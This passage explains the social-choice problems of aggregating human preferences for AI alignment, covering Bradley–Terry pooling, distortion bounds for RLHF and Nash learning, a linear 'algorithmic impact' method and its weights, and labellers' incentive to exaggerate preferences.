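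### Why pooling doesn't supply a common unit

Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choice frequencies don't determine which answer has the higher average utility unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its lead in utility. In the Bradley–Terry model, the relationship isn't linear. Suppose three quarters of people choose A over B 65 per cent of the time and the rest choose it 5 per cent of the time. Overall, the choices split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But A's score minus B's is 0.62 for the larger group and −2.94 for the smaller one, so B leads by 0.27 on average.

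*Distortion of AI Alignment* bounds the loss from choosing with such data, assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by the same number η. Halpern and colleagues report that the loss is measured as the best possible average utility divided by what a method achieves in the worst case. For large η, this ratio is at least about η for the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score, and could grow as fast as η². For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison from each person can guarantee a lower ratio. These guarantees don't solve the problem of comparing people's utilities, because they assume a common unit through the shared range and the shared η.

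### Linear utilities and weights set by the designer

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that keeps people's preferences separate until the end. It describes each answer by a list of features, assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, and estimates the weights from that person's own choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

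A whole system's "impact" is how far its choices shift each feature compared with choosing at random between two options. A person's benefit is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. If a chatbot's impact is +0.3 on scholarships and −0.1 on brevity, a parent with weights of 2 and 1 gains 0.5, and a university with weights of −1 and 1 loses 0.4. Since each benefit is a simple sum, finding the system with the highest weighted total benefit is a standard linear optimisation problem.

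Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted totals with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that a group's preference must take this form if that preference satisfies the expected-utility conditions and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. But the theorem doesn't establish how one person's units compare with another's, since multiplying someone's utility by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the total unchanged. Here, the units come from the Bradley–Terry fits and the designer sets the weights. The fits also penalise large feature weights, so a person with fewer recorded choices will tend to get smaller scores and less influence on the total.

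People could exploit a rule that takes the size of preferences into account. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, anyone whose labels count in standard RLHF can benefit by exaggerating all her preferences by the same factor. A parent who would honestly choose the answer with scholarships 73 per cent of the time gains by choosing it more often, and further exaggeration always helps her.

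One remedy is to settle each choice between two answers by a vote that ignores how strongly people prefer their side, so nobody gains by exaggerating. This can badly hurt a minority with a strong preference, like the users who depend on information about the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a version that decides each question as a randomly chosen person would. Its total utility, with everyone weighted equally, fell short of the highest possible total by 15.7 per cent on choices about who should receive a kidney, 26.0 per cent on chatbot answers and 41.8 per cent on driverless-car dilemmas. Those percentages come from adding up people's fitted utilities, so they depend on the same units.

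Another option is to maximise the total while guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit, which has the same effect as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Among 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers, some did worse than under random choice when the system maximised the total, as did some under standard RLHF. Setting a minimum kept each person's loss within a chosen limit, but the closer that limit was to zero, the more the average benefit fell.

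A minimum of exactly zero needs no common unit, because multiplying a person's scores by ten can't turn a loss into a gain. But the total that the system maximises above that minimum still depends on the weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set them.
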